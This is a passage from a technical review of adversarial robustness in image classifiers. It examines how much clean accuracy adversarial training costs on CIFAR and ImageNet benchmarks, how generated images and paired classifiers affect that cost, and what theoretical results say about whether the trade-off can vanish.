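The choice of reference matters even more when testing whether larger networks lose less clean accuracy. Nobody has published a standard CIFAR-10 accuracy for the WRN-70-16, so Bunzel substitutes the 95.34% of a WRN-40-8, which has about a seventh of the parameters. Of the 96 architecture matches for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 55 rely on such a substitute.

The substitute for a standard WRN-70-16 scores lower than a standard WRN-28-10, which distorts the comparison. By VanillaBench's figures, the best WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues loses 2.09 points of clean accuracy and their best WRN-28-10 loses 3.56, so the larger network seems to reduce the loss by 1.47 points. But 0.66 of those points come from the weaker reference. If a standard WRN-70-16 also reached 96%, the larger network's loss would be 2.75 points and the reduction 0.81. That is a reasonable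 guess, since Zagoruyko and Komodakis gained nothing from widening a WRN-28-10 further, but only a training run could confirm it or rule it out, and Bunzel lists such runs as future work.

When Bunzel recomputed the mean with exact matches only, it rose from 7.59 to 7.92 points, which Bunzel takes as a sign that the substitutes cause no systematic bias on CIFAR-10. The test is weak because the two averages cover different robust models. The smallest gap in the comparison, 0.11 points, also comes from a substitute, for one of the pairs of networks that contains a standard ResNet-152 but was matched to the WRN-40-8.

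Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, although their mean is 87.49%. Another gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, above the tables' best ImageNet score of 91.00%. The tables agree with RobustBench wherever the two can be compared, so the numbers here come from the tables.

### Do generated images also help standard training?

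The best robust models were trained on millions of generated images, but the standard models they are compared with were not. If those images also raise the accuracy of a normally trained network, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is larger than the current gap between the two.

Generated images do seem to help standard training. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) reports tests of residual networks given standard training with up to a million generated CIFAR-10 images. Images from older generators helped when the network was overfitting, which happened without the usual random cropping and flipping of the training photographs. Images from EDM, a newer generator, clearly improved test accuracy even with cropping and flipping.

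Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, asked how many generated images are worth one real photograph. They trained EDM from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 or on 50%, 10% or 1% of it, mixed its output with the same photographs, and gave a ResNet-110 standard training on the mixture. Accuracy rose in every case, by less and less as they added images. Their fitted formula is

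$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \approx 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\,\Big(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}} - 1\Big)$$

where $n_{\text{base}}$ is the number of original photographs and $n_{\text{syn}}$ the number of generated images that help as much as $n_{\text{real}}$ additional photographs. Starting from 5,000 photographs, it takes about 6,700 generated images to match 5,000 more real ones, but about 67,000 to match 15,000 more. The formula is only a rough guide. At 25,000 photographs it implies that generated images are worth more than real ones, which contradicts the researchers' own finding that real images are always better.

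Their generated images had an FID of 8.33, much worse than that of the images used in recent adversarial training, so better images might help standard training more. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) adds generated versions of only the photographs that a network fails to learn early in training. This lowered the test error of a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But the generator, GLIDE, was trained on images outside CIFAR-10, so some of the benefit may come from them.

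None of these experiments used the wide residual networks on the leaderboard. The closest evidence is that web photographs added 0.4 points of clean accuracy to Carmon and colleagues' normally trained WRN-28-10. If generated images did the same, the clean-accuracy cost of the robust WRN-28-10 would rise from 3.56 to about 4 points. The explanation for the shrinking cost would still hold, because the first million EDM images added 6.58 points to an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, about sixteen times the standard model's gain from photographs.

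### Pairing a robust network with a standard one

The two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench with the smallest gap to the best standard model avoid part of the cost by using two networks. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, proposed mixing the output probabilities of a standard and a robust classifier. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, developed a version that needs no further training. In both, the probability of each class is a weighted average,

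$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

with $\alpha$ between one half and one, so that the robust network has at least as much say as the standard one.

An attacker can fool the standard network completely, and in the worst case it then gives all its probability to one wrong class. That adds $1-\alpha$ to the wrong class in the mixture. Suppose the robust network still prefers the right class, with a lead of $m$ over the next one. The right class wins if $\alpha m$ is at least $1-\alpha$, or

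$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, for example, a lead of 0.25 is enough. On an unaltered image, a correct prediction from the standard network overrides a wrong one from the robust network if the robust network's lead is less than 0.25.

The method therefore works well if the robust network has a large lead when it is right, even under attack, and a small lead when it is wrong, even on clean images. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many published robust models. Standard networks, by contrast, are often more confident when an attacker has fooled them than when they correctly classify a clean image.

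MixedNUTS strengthens the useful pattern and removes the harmful one:

1. It replaces the standard network's probabilities with a single vote for its top class, so that a fooled network can't gain influence by being confident.
2. It rescales the robust network's class scores, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the result to a power. This widens large leads and narrows small ones, and almost never changes which class comes first.
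3. It searches a grid of 512 settings for the three numbers that control the second step, and works out $\alpha$ for each. The best setting lets the standard network correct as many clean mistakes as possible, while a fixed share of the robust network's correct answers under attack stay above the threshold.

Once the researchers have attacked the robust network on a small set of images, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The table compares the two pairs with single networks. The robust half of each pair is a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images.

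| Classifier | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 alone (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing: ResNet-152 + WRN-70-16 + mixing network | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS: ResNet-152 + WRN-70-16 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ViT-B/2 alone, β = 2 (Wu and colleagues) | 95.21% | 71.22% |

Compared with the single WRN-70-16, MixedNUTS gained 1.94 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.98 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gained 1.98 and lost 2.63. Lowering β gains about 1.3 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost, so by that ratio MixedNUTS improved the trade-off and adaptive smoothing did not. However, the ratio comes from a smaller network trained with fewer generated images, and the robust network in each pair may not be exactly the one in the first row.

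Both pairs run two large networks on every image. RobustBench also marks them as using images from outside CIFAR-10, probably to train the standard network, which can use any training data. The pairs therefore show that a system can be both accurate and fairly robust, but not that adversarial training itself now loses less clean accuracy. More recent single networks have caught up with them, including the ViT-B/2 in the last row and the one that Huang and colleagues aligned with a diffusion model, which has 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy.

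### Training objectives that need no extra images

Several groups have tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by changing only what the network learns from the 50,000 photographs. Three recent methods give quite different results. Each row compares a method with the baseline it builds on, using the same architecture.

| Method | Network | Clean, baseline → method | Robust, baseline → method |
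|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (2025) | WRN-32-10 | 87.32 → 91.03 | 46.11 → 52.91 |
| RPAT (2025) | WRN-34-10 | 86.66 → 87.57 | 55.64 → 55.79 |
| RAAT (2026) | WRN-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 |

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two copies of the same network, one on ordinary images and the other on attacked ones. They keep a running average of the two sets of weights throughout training. From epoch 75 of 120, they copy this average back into both networks at regular intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. The final classifier is this average, so it is no larger than a normal one. Training a single network on the sum of the two losses did much worse, with 89.27% clean and 44.81% robust accuracy.

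Generalist's gain in robust accuracy looks larger than it is, because weight averaging also improves plain adversarial training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) lists a WRN-34-10 with weight averaging and no other changes at 87.66% clean and 52.65% robust accuracy. Generalist has almost the same robust accuracy as that slightly deeper network and 3.37 points more clean accuracy, which is a large gain for a method that uses no extra images. The clean-accuracy gain is about half of what the first million EDM images added to a WRN-28-10, although those images also added nearly nine points of robust accuracy.

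Wang and Liu developed RPAT after comparing a robust network's class scores for images before and after an attack. The scores moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training already makes the network insensitive enough around these difficult images, and that the boundary between classes is too close to them. RPAT therefore adds a penalty that encourages the scores to change at a steady rate between the original image and the attacked one, instead of hardly changing at all. In the table, both RPAT and its baseline also use CutMix. Without CutMix, RPAT raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. However, adding the penalty to the MART loss with a ResNet-18 lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%.

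*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAAT, which treats borderline images differently during training. These are images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack a tenth as strong as usual. Weakening the training attack on them hardly changed robust accuracy and could raise clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. RAAT uses a weaker attack on the borderline images and adds a penalty that makes predictions vary smoothly between two altered versions of the same image. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by 0.77 points and robust accuracy by 1.20 points. On the larger WRN-28-10, the clean gain was 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs.

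None of the three methods comes close to the robustness of models trained with generated images. Generalist has the highest clean accuracy of the three, about 5 points below a 96% reference, and its robust accuracy is 52.91%. The WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images loses 3.56 points of clean accuracy and reaches 67.31% robust accuracy.

### Other attacks and datasets

RobustBench has separate lists for other attack limits and datasets, and Bunzel computed the same gaps for them. The ImageNet list uses much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacks on it can change each colour value by at most 4/255.

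| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Mean gap to the best standard model | Mean gap to exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

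The ℓ2 limit of 128/255 is much tighter. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 makes a total change, measured in ℓ2, about three and a half times as large as this limit allows. With 50 million generated images, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues reached 95.54% clean and 84.86% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 limit. Its clean accuracy is 0.20 points above Bunzel's borrowed reference of 95.34%, as if adversarial training had improved it. But it is 0.46 points below the 96.00% of a standard WRN-28-10 and 3.96 points below the best model. With differences this small, whether adversarial training seems to reduce clean accuracy at all depends on the choice of reference.

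Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With the same 50-million-image recipe, the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues is 3.73 points below its standard counterpart on CIFAR-10 and 8.17 points below it on CIFAR-100. The relative increase in mistakes is larger on CIFAR-10, however. Adversarial training nearly doubled the number of mistakes there and raised it by about 40% on CIFAR-100, where the standard network already gets almost one image in five wrong.

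The best single CIFAR-100 model is the WRN-70-16 from the same work, with 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy to 83.08% and lowered robust accuracy to 41.80%, a far better trade-off than on CIFAR-10. RobustBench also lists adaptive smoothing, with 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Both methods combine a robust model with a standard one, and both have higher clean accuracy than a standard WRN-28-10 (80.75%), so their standard models must be much stronger than the wide residual networks used as references.

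The exact matches matter most on CIFAR-100. Bunzel's mean gap there is 13.96 points for exact matches and 17.47 with substitutes included, but at least one substitute is wrong. The WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its reference. This implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the mean gap of 8.52 points is probably too small because the reference scores come from the original training recipes, and improved ones exist. One robust model even beats its reference by 0.39 points. The most robust ImageNet model by AutoAttack accuracy, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.20 points below that of the best standard model, even though the attack limit is half as large as on CIFAR-10. Methods that reduce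 the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may help less on ImageNet. On a WRN-50-2, Generalist raised clean accuracy from 68.46% to 68.92% and robust accuracy from 38.14% to 39.60%.

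## What theory says about why the cost shrinks and whether it can vanish

Wang and colleagues' best WRN-28-10 still has 3.56 points less clean accuracy than a standard network of the same design. Theorists have offered two main explanations for such a loss. It may come from a shortage of training images, in which case enough images would remove it. Or the images may contain clues that help an ordinary classifier but that an attacker can reverse, in which case some loss would remain however many images researchers add. A separate line of theory concerns how many parameters a network needs to fit its training images without becoming easy to attack.

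### A shortage of images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, centred on $\theta$ for class +1 and on $-\theta$ for class −1. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, while the noise in each number has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$, so the class is hard to tell from any single number.

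One labeled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier uses that example as its weights and checks whether a new example points in the same direction. At each coordinate, two examples from the same class agree only slightly more often than chance, but over thousands of coordinates the agreement adds up to a score of about $d$ in favour of the right class.

Under attack this classifier fails. Its weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who can change every number by $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the weights, or about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ labeled examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The damage then falls below the score when

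$$\frac{\epsilon\, d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

This rough calculation gives the same rate as the theorem. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. The limit applies to every kind of classifier, so in this model a larger network can't make up for having too few examples.

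How many more examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, whose data are all +1s and −1s, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each altered number back to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The same rounding does not work on colour photographs, whose pixels take many values.

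Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the same bell-curve model, most of the extra examples don't need labels. They trained a classifier on a few labeled examples, enough to get at least two thirds of new ones right. They then labeled a large unlabeled set with it and averaged that set to get the final classifier. The wrong labels weaken the average, but the right ones outnumber them, so the average still points in the right direction, and the noise cancels as the set grows. The unlabeled set has to be larger than a labeled one by a constant factor. The constants in their proofs put this factor at 72, but they are probably loose. The result fits the finding that even a fairly inaccurate classifier was good enough to label DDPM images.

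Irrelevant examples slow this down but do not stop it. If only half of the unlabeled set belongs to the two classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many examples in total. Web photographs and the output of poor generators both include irrelevant images.

If a shortage of images is the whole explanation, adding images should reduce the clean-accuracy cost until it disappears, and adding parameters alone should do nothing. Much of this matches the measurements. Generated images raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks far more than extra photographs did for standard networks. But the gains levelled off well below the accuracy of standard networks, and a larger network gained a little more from the same images. The levelling off is weak evidence against the explanation, because generated images are not fresh samples from the distribution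 the photographs came from.

#### A loss that appears although a perfect classifier exists

The bell-curve results are about how much data robust accuracy requires. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) instead asked why training on altered images makes a model worse on unaltered ones. They found that even in linear prediction without noise, where one set of weights is perfect on both altered and unaltered examples, adding correctly labeled examples can increase error on unaltered ones.

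Their three-feature example shows how. Suppose the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0, and the one ordinary training example reveals only the weight on the third. Many weights fit that example, and the training method picks the smallest, which sets the first two to 0. Now add an extra example in which the first two features are both 1. Its correct output is 1, and the smallest weights that produce it are ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second feature varies much more than the first among real inputs, the new error in the second weight outweighs the improvement in the first. The table uses invented variances of 1 and 10.

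| Method | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| With the extra example | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| With the extra example, staying close to the ordinary model | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last row is a small version of robust self-training. Among all weights that fit both examples, it selects those whose predictions on typical unlabeled inputs differ least from the ordinary model's. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in this linear setting, with unlimited unlabeled data, the result is never worse than the ordinary model on unaltered inputs, and is as accurate on altered inputs as on unaltered ones. The true weights also fit both examples, so moving from the ordinary model to the nearest weights that fit both can't increase the distance to the true weights.

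They found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the number of labeled photographs grew. Adding 500,000 web photographs to plain adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. Their standard model had 95.2%, so the clean-accuracy cost fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. A standard model trained with the same web photographs has 96.4%, though, which makes the remaining cost 4.6 points. For attacks weaker than 8/255, the self-trained model was more accurate on unaltered images than the standard one at every training-set size they tried, so the cost can vanish when the attack is weak enough.

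#### What the theory says about generated images

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) splits the extra error of a model trained with generated images into two parts. One part comes from mistakes in the pseudo-labels, and the other comes from the difference between generated and real images.

In their linear models, the method doesn't help when there is no attack, because a model trained on unlimited pseudo-labeled images reproduces the ordinary classifier's errors. It does help under attack, because the errors in the pseudo-labels do less damage than the errors that adversarial training makes on a small dataset. The best ordinary model depends only on how the output relates to the input, while the best robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Unlabeled images provide information about that distribution, and so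 do a generator's built-in assumptions about how pictures vary.

A poor generator adds error that more of its images can't remove, so with equal weights on real and generated images there is a best number to add. Xing and colleagues also proved that a larger generated set is always better if the weight on it is chosen well. They tested this by training networks to tell airplanes from cars with 1,000 labeled photographs and a set of unlabeled ones, half of which showed other things. With 2,000 unlabeled photographs, robust accuracy was 76.1% with equal weights and 79.4% with a weight adjusted automatically during training. With 18,000, it was 86.2% and 87.7%. The result agrees with Gowal and colleagues' finding that coloured blurs helped only when most of each batch was real.

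These proofs cover linear and logistic models. Xing extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, but these are still far simpler than a WRN-28-10. The theory is also about error under attack, so its results on mixing may not lead to the best clean accuracy.

### A loss built into the images

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where no amount of data helps. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones:

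- The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability $p$, for example 95%.
- Each of the $d$ weak features is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the class, but with $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, a classifier that ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$ can make every weak feature look as if it came from the other class, so the average favors the wrong class. If $d$ is 3,072, that change is about 0.11, which is tiny next to the strong feature.

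Now take any classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all examples, so within that 5% it must be right at least four times in five, by trusting the weak features over the strong one. The attacker picks an example whose strong feature is right and shifts its weak features. The altered example is now indistinguishable from one of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong, and the classifier assigns it to the other class at least four times in five. It therefore withstands the attack on at most a fifth of these examples, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. Dividing the errors differently gives a lower total. In general, a classifier with clean error $\delta$ satisfies

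$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, 76% when it is 96%, and 95% when it is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both, and adversarial training finds that classifier. Even with unlimited data, its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than that of a classifier that averages the weak features.

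*VanillaBench* still cites this work as showing that the trade-off is inherent, as Bunzel puts it in a review of earlier research, but the theorem shows this only for one invented distribution. More recently, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in another Gaussian model, adversarial training leaves a constant excess of ordinary error even with infinite data, except in a special case. Neither proof establishes whether photographs resemble the model it uses.

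Clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2018. If the whole loss of clean accuracy were inherent, more training images or parameters could reduce it only by lowering robustness. Most of the 2018 loss was therefore avoidable, though a smaller part may be inherent.

#### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether attacks at the usual limit could move an image from one class into another. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, which is also how the attacker's limit is measured. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212, or 54 of the 255 levels, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. The attacker can move an image by only 0.031, or 8 levels.

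From this they derived a classifier that is, in principle, both accurate and robust. Each class has a region, the set of all possible images of that class, and the classifier assigns an image to the class whose region is nearest. If any two regions are at least $2r$ apart, moving an image by less than $r$ can't bring it closer to the wrong one. With the CIFAR-10 measurement, $r$ would be 27 levels, more than three times the size of the usual attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic. They add that the construction of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet their separation condition, since its bell-shaped classes overlap, and that this construction needs an attack as large as the distance between the averages of the weak features.

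The existence of such a classifier doesn't mean that anyone can train it. Building it requires knowing the full region of each class, and 50,000 photographs mark only scattered points in those regions. With only those points, the rule amounts to finding the most similar training image, pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to recognize photographs. Separation is also easy to achieve under this distance measure, because two pictures count as 54 levels apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much. And separation between the images in a dataset doesn't guarantee separation between all possible images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Some attacked test images no longer clearly show their labeled class to people.

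Their training experiments suggest that the difficulty is generalization. A network trained with plain adversarial training classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under a PGD attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 49.94 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed both gaps. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy by 0.23 points. Both runs used the same images, so what looks like a shortage of images is partly a lack of good constraints on the network.

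Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a robust classifier may have to be impractically large even when the classes are well separated. A network with roughly $N \cdot d$ parameters can classify $N$ separated training examples perfectly under attack. But the size needed for low error on new examples under attack can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and ordinary classification is easy. If the examples lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the size grows exponentially with $k$ instead. They conjecture that this limit, rather than a flaw in the training algorithms, causes the drop in accuracy under attack from training to test images.

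These bounds describe the worst case, meaning the hardest data that meets their conditions, and photographs may be easier. The bounds imply that a sevenfold increase in parameters should help only a little, as it did for clean accuracy. But robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved too fast with ordinary-sized networks for the worst case to be a good guide.

### Cases where more data widens the gap

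Neither explanation covers how the cost changes as the training set grows toward unlimited size. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) works this out at every training set size for a linear classifier on two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The paper compares a robust and a standard classifier on unaltered examples using a loss that also counts confidence, so the gap it reports is not a difference in accuracy.

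The result depends on whether the attack limit $\epsilon$ is larger or smaller than the signal $\mu$, the average size of a feature. The robust classifier uses a feature only if its average in the training data is larger than $\epsilon$, since otherwise the attacker could reverse its sign.

- **Attack weaker than the signal.** The gap widens at first, because the standard classifier learns faster, and then closes completely. With noise twice as large as the signal, it widens until at least the sixth example if $\epsilon$ is half of $\mu$, and until at least the eighteenth if $\epsilon$ is 90% of $\mu$.
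- **Attack stronger than the signal.** The gap widens with every added example and never closes. In a small dataset, a feature's average often exceeds $\epsilon$ by luck, so the robust classifier uses the feature and benefits from it on unaltered examples. With more data the average settles at its true value and the classifier drops the feature.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust classifier's loss on unaltered examples instead of the gap. When the classifier is trained against a weak attack, this loss always falls as training data is added. When the attack is strong, the loss eventually rises with each added example. In between, when $\epsilon$ is slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again. The period in which it rises becomes arbitrarily long as $\epsilon$ approaches $\mu$.

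A gap that opens and then closes as the training set grows may explain two findings that seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped ordinary accuracy on small training sets and hurt it on larger ones, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the set grew. Differences in attack and training set-up might also explain the conflict.

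The theorem of Chen and colleagues also shows how both main explanations can be right. The gap that remains with unlimited data is a sum over features, and only features no stronger than the attack contribute to it. If photographs contain some features stronger than 8/255 and others weaker, extra images would remove the part of the cost due to the stronger features and leave the rest. The cost would then fall quickly and level off above zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy rose and levelled off, and none of the large generated sets lowered it by more than the noise between runs. These experiments can't show that the final level is a true limit, because longer training and other network designs have since raised it.

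### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, approached the problem from the side of network size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A small constant means that a small change to an image can't change the output much. For $n$ training examples with $d$ dimensions each, and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that fitting the data below its noise level requires

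$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels and $\varepsilon$ is how far below that level the training error goes. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data at all, but a smooth fit takes about $n \cdot d$.

The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function of $d$ variables is nearly constant over most of its inputs when $d$ is large, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ noisy labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ functions. For one of them to match the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

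The law assumes that the output changes smoothly with the parameters, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the labels contain some noise. It also assumes that the inputs follow a distribution on which smooth functions stay close to their average, or a mixture of such distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several conditions, including the independence of the examples and the restriction to a single output, which matters for a classifier with ten classes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the inputs but gives a weaker bound, $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not include the dimension.

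For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, $n \cdot d$ is about 154 million, between the 36 million parameters of a WRN-28-10 and the 267 million of a WRN-70-16. This match is weaker than it looks, because Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much smaller than the number of pixel values, since photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. For MNIST they take it to be between 15 and 150 instead of 784. They call their comparison with real networks highly speculative. They also point out that the law covers regression with a limit on the overall size of the change, and that it relates smoothness to training error, whereas robust accuracy is measured on test images.

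Connecting the law to test images is still an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes progress by proving that a smooth function that fits its training data below the noise level must do worse under attack on new data than on the training data. Its bound on smoothness holds for any distribution but grows only as $n^{1/d}$. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions that is about 1.004, so the bound barely constrains smoothness for photographs unless their effective dimension is very small.

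The law predicts that a larger network can fit the same images more smoothly, and that more images require a larger network to stay equally smooth. With 50 million generated images, $n \cdot d$ would be about 154 billion, nearly 600 times the number of parameters in a WRN-70-16. Such networks still became more robust when trained on these images. The law does not apply to them because they never fit that many attacked images below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early has the same effect.

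The measured effects of model size agree with the direction of the law's prediction. In most comparisons, increasing network size raised robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Extra generated images also raised robust accuracy more in larger networks than in smaller ones. The law does not predict clean accuracy, because a smooth function can still misclassify an unaltered test image.
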